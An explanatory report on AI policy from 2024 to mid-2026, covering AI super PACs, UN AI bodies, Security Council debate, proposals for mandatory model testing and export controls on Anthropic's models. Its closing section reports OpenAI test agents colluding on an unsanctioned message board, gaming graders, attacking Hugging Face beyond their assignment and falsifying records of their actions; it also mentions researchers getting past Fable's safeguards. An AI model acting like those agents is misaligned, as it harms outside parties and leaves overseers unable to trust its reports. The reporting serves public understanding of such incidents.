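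The largest group, Leading the Future, supports candidates who want a single national approach and light regulation. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026). By June 2026 its backing included $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, although OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group. The Brockmans separately gave $25 million to Trump's political funds in 2025.

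Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that $20 million of this was for a California group and $45 million for one called the American Technology Excellence Project.

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

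The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June, and said the spending had at least drawn attention to AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the groups had changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. By then, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

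The money's influence is hard to judge. Leading the Future's advertisements were mostly about subjects such as immigration and the economy rather than AI, so a victory for one of its candidates is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might still hesitate to sponsor a similar bill.

### Why the requests changed

Altman may have changed his mind about licensing, or he may have adapted to a government that did not want it. He told Schatz that experience had made him more afraid of regulation going wrong, which supports the first explanation. Obsolete reports that he also told the podcast Hard Fork that a detailed, multi-year process of writing rules could fall behind the technology. That worry was just as reasonable in 2023, and he did not tell the Senate that powerful models had turned out to be less dangerous than he had feared.

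The timing supports the second explanation. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that Altman brought his new message "with another political party in power". OpenAI had asked for a purely voluntary federal framework less than two months after Trump took office. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offers the guess that Altman was trying to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes".

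But the companies had begun to retreat from binding rules while Biden was still president. OpenAI lobbied against parts of the EU's draft in 2022 and opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Anthropic had stopped asking for a pass-or-fail standard by the summer of 2024. The change of government therefore explains Altman's public statements better than it explains how OpenAI responded to bills. OpenAI's commercial interests probably mattered too. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models much more powerful than those on sale, and by 2025 a licence requirement might well have applied to OpenAI's next product.

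Anthropic showed that a lab could still disagree with the administration. It endorsed SB 53 and funded candidates who wanted more oversight. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His charge has some basis, since Anthropic already published a safety framework and SB 53 would cost it little. But the law exempts small developers from most of its duties, so it is a poor way to keep them out of the market.

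## 2024 to mid-2026: the General Assembly builds institutions while the Council debates

While the United States was moving away from licensing, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly conference of governments. Neither can make binding rules. The Security Council, which can, held an open debate on AI in September 2025 but adopted nothing. The United States objected to international control of AI in both the Assembly and the Council, but it had a veto only in the Council.

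### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and does not cover military uses. Its strongest line, quoted by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, calls on governments and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution is not binding. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, called it "just the first step".

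China followed with its own resolution on 1 July, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support. In ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Ambassador Fu Cong said the American text was "more general", while China's was about capacity-building. This means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and data to use AI.

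The United States and China could support each other's resolutions partly because neither text required them to give anything up. The Chinese resolution mentions transferring technology to developing countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so the technology's owner can refuse. Fu also used the occasion to attack a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The resolution did nothing to stop that rule, which would be binding.

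### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

The advisory body that Guterres had announced to the Council in 2023 published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. This was its main argument for governing AI through the UN.

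The body recommended seven measures instead of an agency: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a data framework and an AI office in the UN secretariat.

Governments took up the first two almost at once. On 22 September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), but left the details to later negotiations.

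Governments handled military AI separately. In the Pact, they promised only to keep assessing its risks. The Assembly went a little further on 24 December 2024 with a resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the resolution affirmed that international law, including the laws of war, fully applies to military AI, and called for responsible and "human-centred" use. Guterres followed with a 2025 report that recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

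### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

Costa Rica and Spain led another eleven months of negotiations on the two new bodies, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The terms below come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation on subjects such as safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source models |
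| Who takes part | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Output | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs if it wants | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Reporting | Presents its report at the Dialogue and updates the Assembly up to twice a year | The summaries feed into a later review of the Compact |
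| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |
| Limits | No military AI, and reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | No military AI, and at most two days a year |

The Panel's task is to analyse existing research, and it has no right to inspect a lab, test a model or demand data. Much of the most important information about frontier models is known only inside the companies that build them, so the Panel depends heavily on what those companies choose to publish.

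Its independence depends partly on disclosure. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their declarations up to date, but a declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. The Assembly also invited the private sector to contribute, so an AI company could help pay for the body that assesses its products, although the contribution would have to be public.

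The ban on military subjects still allows the Panel to study civilian products that endanger international security, such as a commercial chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. The Panel may not study an army's targeting software, even if it runs on the same model as the chatbot.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue either body when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution calls for annual Dialogues but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation.

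Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House called the new bodies "a symbolic triumph" and the world's most inclusive approach to governing AI. In an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, she added that in practice they looked "mostly powerless". She is right if power means the ability to compel. The Panel could still matter by giving governments without their own experts a shared account of the risks, but only if they read and believe it.

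### South Korea brings AI back to the Council

Greece, France and South Korea organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI for Council members in April 2025. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the Council's next formal meeting on AI built on it.

That meeting, the Council's third formal one on AI, took place on 24 September 2025, during the Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders in New York. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired it.

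In its concept note, South Korea asked members to discuss how to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits for peace and security, including what the Council's role should be, and to share good practice, including in military uses. It also asked which dangers from misuse were most immediate, how the Council could address them "through its tools and mandates", and how the Council could strengthen work already under way elsewhere. Security Council Report's preview of the debate does not mention a draft text.

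Lee told the Council that technological progress could not realistically be reversed. He said countries should compete for their national interests while cooperating for everyone's benefit, and asked the Council to "seek new collective responses". The United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), contains no specific proposal from him for these responses.

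Guterres, who spoke first, listed four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, protection against AI-made disinformation in conflicts, and help for countries without AI capacity. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control. He presented the Panel and the Dialogue as practical tools for making AI safer and asked governments to nominate experts. As in 2023, he addressed most of his requests to governments in general and did not ask the Council for a resolution.

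### Bengio and Choi

The Council had heard from Anthropic and Meta in 2023 and 2024, but this time both outside experts spoke as academics. Yoshua Bengio, who had called for licences at the Senate in 2023, told the Council that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years if current trends continued. He said scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people.

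Bengio cited three risks from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts that he chairs. AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few countries, companies or individuals. It could help malicious users carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons. And people could lose control of it, perhaps irreversibly. He thought governments should plan for a loss of control even if its probability was small.

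His most useful suggestion for the Council was research into software and hardware that could show whether a country was complying with an agreement, much as inspectors do for nuclear material. He wanted this because countries that do not trust each other will not keep an agreement they cannot check. Such checks would help most if rivals race mainly because they distrust each other.

Bengio also supported a call that more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had made that week for international "red lines" on unacceptable AI risks. Its supporters, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, which was more than Altman had asked the Senate for that May.

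Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, was more concerned with who gets to build AI. She said the field had bet on ever larger models, which only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford. She wanted governments to fund riskier research into systems that learn from far less data, to share computing power and multilingual data publicly, and to train researchers across borders. Leading models also worked worse in many languages other than English, and she did not think developers could fix this by patching gaps afterwards.

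Choi's programme would spread AI more widely but make Bengio's harder to carry out. If small, cheap models became as capable as large ones, many more people could build dangerous systems without the giant data centres that inspectors can find. Neither speaker addressed this conflict.

### Washington rejects central control, and Moscow rejects the forum

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States and said it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said stood in the way of progress. He argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes governments more likely to use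 AI for tyranny. Instead of global rules, he proposed that American companies export whole AI systems to allies and trade partners.

The Stimson Center, a think tank, noted how much this differed from the American message at the previous meeting. Nine months earlier, Blinken had told the Council that its members should help set and eventually enforce international norms on AI.

China moved in the other direction. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, called the Council's role in AI governance and in managing new security risks indispensable. In 2023 China had suggested little more for the Council than studying AI's effects on conflict and improving the UN's tools. Ma now wanted it to attend to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks and to promote a joint international response. He also wanted AI to stay under human control, and large countries to be especially careful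 with military uses. But he gave as much weight to China's older complaint about "high fences" around technology, and he did not propose a resolution either.

Russia still objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its representative doubted that such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might impose rules that preserved their lead. Russia wanted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons left to specialised bodies that every country can join, and it welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. It also warned that a reckless race for AI could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future".

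Russia took the danger seriously but did not want the Council to deal with it. The United States dismissed the gravest danger and did not want any international body in control. Either could have vetoed a binding resolution on frontier AI, and moving the work to a forum open to all states would have satisfied Russia but not the United States.

### The fear of being left behind

Many developing countries saw exclusion as the most pressing danger. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold both the technology and the data of the communities it affects. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Its internet coverage is 38 per cent, against a world average above 68 per cent. Only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted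 the necessary regulations on information technology. Attaf said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and private companies holding so much power. His request overlaps with what Bengio and Clark had told the Council, but the priorities differ. A country with few computers gains little from a rule that restrains frontier labs without giving it access to the technology, so support from such countries for safety rules is likely to depend on an offer of technology or money. China made an offer of this kind, promising developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

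Some speakers made proposals for the Council. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI and security, which the Stimson Center thought could be a practical way forward. Guyana wanted the Council to use AI to detect sanctions evasion and ceasefire violations. Panama said the private development of AI could not keep escaping public scrutiny, and asked the Council to promote independent audits of AI systems. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and to enforce limits on its use against people.

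Morocco, which was not a Council member, made the proposal that would have had the most legal force if adopted. Its representative suggested that the Council consider an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities that might reach terrorists and other non-state actors. National laws passed under such a resolution could bind frontier labs. The permanent members might find it easier to accept because it would not restrict their own armed forces, just as Resolution 1540 did not restrict their nuclear weapons. But Morocco gave the idea only one sentence, and no Council member spoke afterwards, since all fifteen had already had their turn.

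Lee suspended the meeting after three hours until the next afternoon, with speakers still on his list. The debate led to no Council resolution or statement on AI. Guterres formally launched the Global Dialogue elsewhere at the UN on the day the meeting was due to resume.

### A vote the United States could lose

Guterres's office took applications for the Panel, and he recommended 40 people to the Assembly. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on one.

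The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The representative said the UN should concentrate on its core missions, such as international peace and security, and leave alone the technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. But when the Council discussed AI as a matter of peace and security five months earlier, the United States had rejected central control there too.

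The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that many American allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to agree and publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

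The Assembly has no veto, so a majority could appoint the Panel over the objections of the United States, which has the most frontier labs, but could not give it any power over those labs. Only the Council could oblige governments to regulate them, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution to do so.

This division of labour suits governments that want to discuss AI without making binding commitments. It is poorly suited to the inspectorate that company chiefs called for in 2023, which would need wide membership and the consent of the countries it inspected.

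### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Panel chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. According to the United Nations' summary (2026), the report's central finding is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew.

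*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel estimated that about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The Panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because the Panel's mandate ruled them out and because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This protects the Panel, but it also allows a government to accept every finding without acting.

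The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The UN presented it as a forum for all 193 member states. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A forum where governments make the decisions was therefore likely to focus more on access to AI than on frontier labs.

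In his opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He also asked companies to sign a child safety pledge, under which they would test any system a child can reach, block sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to human help. Under another initiative, companies would disclose their environmental footprint and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. These would be voluntary commitments, like those the White House had collected in 2023, as Guterres had no power to require more. He also promised the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which his advisory body had proposed two years earlier.

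Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador had said the process was meant to produce tangible outcomes. The written outcome was a co-chairs' summary that governments did not have to endorse. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI is promising but has wide-ranging implications; gaps in computing power, skills and data need investment; human rights, and children especially, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four addresses Guterres's request for common baselines for frontier systems.

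Several of the experts and officials whom Tanner and colleagues brought together later that month were optimistic, and some thought the Geneva discussion had given governments of poorer countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Meanwhile, the great powers were building their own groups. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to host in Shanghai.

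The Panel issued a brief in September 2026 and is due to publish its first full report in 2027. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs.

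## January to August 2026: proposals for mandatory testing, and a summer of incidents

At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei still thought governments should begin with transparency laws and add stronger rules only if the evidence justified them. By June he wanted governments to have the power to keep dangerous models off the market. Within days, the Trump administration used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, without the transparent process he had asked for. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A rule about which models a lab may release would probably not have prevented the break-in.

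### Transparency first, and no chips for China

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away. He meant systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He thought governments would have to act as well as companies, but recommended limited rules "while we learn whether or not there is evidence to support stronger ones". He argued that binding rules can destroy economic value, that they coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right, and that they often backfire when a technology changes quickly.

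Transparency laws suit this plan because companies that have to publish their safety tests and report incidents give lawmakers some of the evidence they need to decide what to regulate. But if powerful AI is a year or two away and Congress takes several years to pass a law, that evidence may arrive too late to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also complained that Anthropic had used the argument for minimal intervention against carefully targeted bills such as SB 1047. The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic pressed for a narrower version of SB 1047 before giving the bill qualified support.

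Amodei was much less cautious about China. Quartz lists chip export controls among his remedies and quotes him as writing that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. According to The Decoder, he also favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but wanted democracies to avoid uses that would make them more like their adversaries.

Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a secure lead in chips would give the United States room to regulate its own labs. But a government that expects rivals to use AI against it has little reason to let them inspect its data centres. Mowshowitz supported the export controls but thought such an adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

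### Altman returns to the IAEA in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. On 19 February Sam Altman told the delegates that the world needed safeguards "urgently, like we have for other powerful technologies" (The Standard, *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*). He suggested that an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate the effort (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026).

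Nine months earlier, Altman had told senators that adopting a European-style approval process would be disastrous. The two statements are compatible if the new body only coordinates. But in 2023, OpenAI's founders wanted an agency that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

Altman also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". This warning is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China, because preserving a few countries' lead also concentrates the technology in them.

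The summit did not take up the idea of an agency. It ended with the New Delhi Declaration, and Nolan (2026) put the accompanying boost to investment at $200 billion. Brookings (2026) observed that the organising theme had shifted from safety to adoption and development. The United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Brookings took that as a sign that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance.

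### Testing models like aircraft

In early June Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had been the right approach while the risks were still vague, which was why Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Drawing on the company's experience with its own safety policy, he wrote that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the compliance work could go into things that hardly mattered, while the largest risks turned out not to be on the list.

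What changed his mind was mainly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold must submit it to a qualified third party for testing.
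2. The tester assesses the model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.
3. The government considers the results and can block the model, or reverse a release, if the risk is unacceptable.

The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents. These requirements went beyond the pre-release standard that Amodei had requested in 2023 and that Anthropic had backed away from in 2024.

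A government testing agency has to compete with the labs for scarce experts, and politicians may put pressure on it. Private testers may be quicker to hire experts, but if developers can choose among them, the most lenient will attract the most business. Government inspection of the testers should help with this, but the inspectors would need to know what a good test looks like. Amodei also wanted the power to block models to cover only the four areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

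The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because the FAA can draw on decades of accidents when it decides what to test, and AI testers have no comparable record. Of the four areas, his case for a power to block models was strongest for hacking. He considered the cyber risk proven, but wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that AI autonomy might not be far behind.

Internationally, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies instead of a global agency. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's conditions, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This plan would avoid a Chinese or Russian veto at the Security Council, but it would leave labs in China outside the rules until China joined,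 so it would not end the race between the United States and China.

David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that regulation could help or harm depending on what was in it. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies, including itself. That addresses part of the charge of regulatory capture, but not the worry about newcomers to the frontier.

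### The government forces Anthropic's models offline

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models had advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing for developing or releasing them.

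On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

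The administration imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, starting immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The administration had rejected licences for frontier AI, but it could still require one under export law because the order of 2 June ruled out only licences based on the order's own provisions.

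It was doubtful that export law extended that far. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions and receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's rules had treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, and had not counted potential access to a technology as a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

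The government's best reply was probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself had warned that Chinese labs were doing this. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

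### A disputed reason

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon, which gave the warning, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said publicly in the administration's defense that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

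Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the flaw narrow and said that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later found that every older model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, hackers lost little when Fable was removed. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

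These are an interested party's tests and recollections, but the government gave little public justification for its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he added that assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

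Politics may also have influenced the export order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that this was prompting speculation. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but it shows why Amodei had wanted protections against favouritism written into law.

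The Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic shut it off.

To get there, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments were voluntary, though Anthropic made them while its best products were under a government ban. It still supported a power to block unsafe releases, and asked for regulation that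 applied equally to every frontier developer.

### A polite request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model at first to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

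OpenAI presented this as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's position. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI went along because it expected that to be the quickest way to a full release. CAISI tested the model, and the administration dropped the restrictions in early July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for 9 July.

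The request does not seem purely voluntary, since the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. Congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In effect, the government now had something like the power Amodei had wanted it to have to block releases, but without a published standard, an independent tester or a right of appeal designed for the purpose. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

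### The break-in at Hugging Face

The week OpenAI released GPT-5.6, copies of the model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was running the copies as AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well they could exploit known weaknesses in software.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at the non-profit Redwood Research. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways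 to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for others on an internal system they all used.

About 1,200 agents joined this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face from 11 July. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and recipients passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had worked on something that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

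The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already found ways to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the grader to check their methods and disqualify them. The attack grew out of their attempts to get round this check. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, though at least one judged the activity malicious and refused.

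There was no sign that the agents set out to harm people or escape from OpenAI. That is only partly reassuring, because the ordinary goal of passing a test was enough to produce a large attack on an outside company. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. Even a low rate matters because people rely on such records to supervise AI agents.

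A good deal remained uncertain:

- The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some messages were missing from their data.
- Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the researchers did not know why. They therefore could not say whether the attack would otherwise have continued.
- Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the new model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. An unreleased OpenAI model was also involved.
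- OpenAI told a security conference in August that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that their compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Both were outside the scope of the investigation.

OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week as the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The central findings are still credible because they rest on the agents' own messages and reasoning, which OpenAI supplied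 even though they were embarrassing to the company.

### What the incident did to the argument about rules

Until July, people who feared a loss of control had relied largely on forecasts and small experiments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called this incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, according to Defense One (2026). The attack wound down within days, so it was not a full loss of control. Michael Kratsios had dismissed existential risks as speculation at the Security Council ten months before, but this incident was much harder for a government to dismiss that way.

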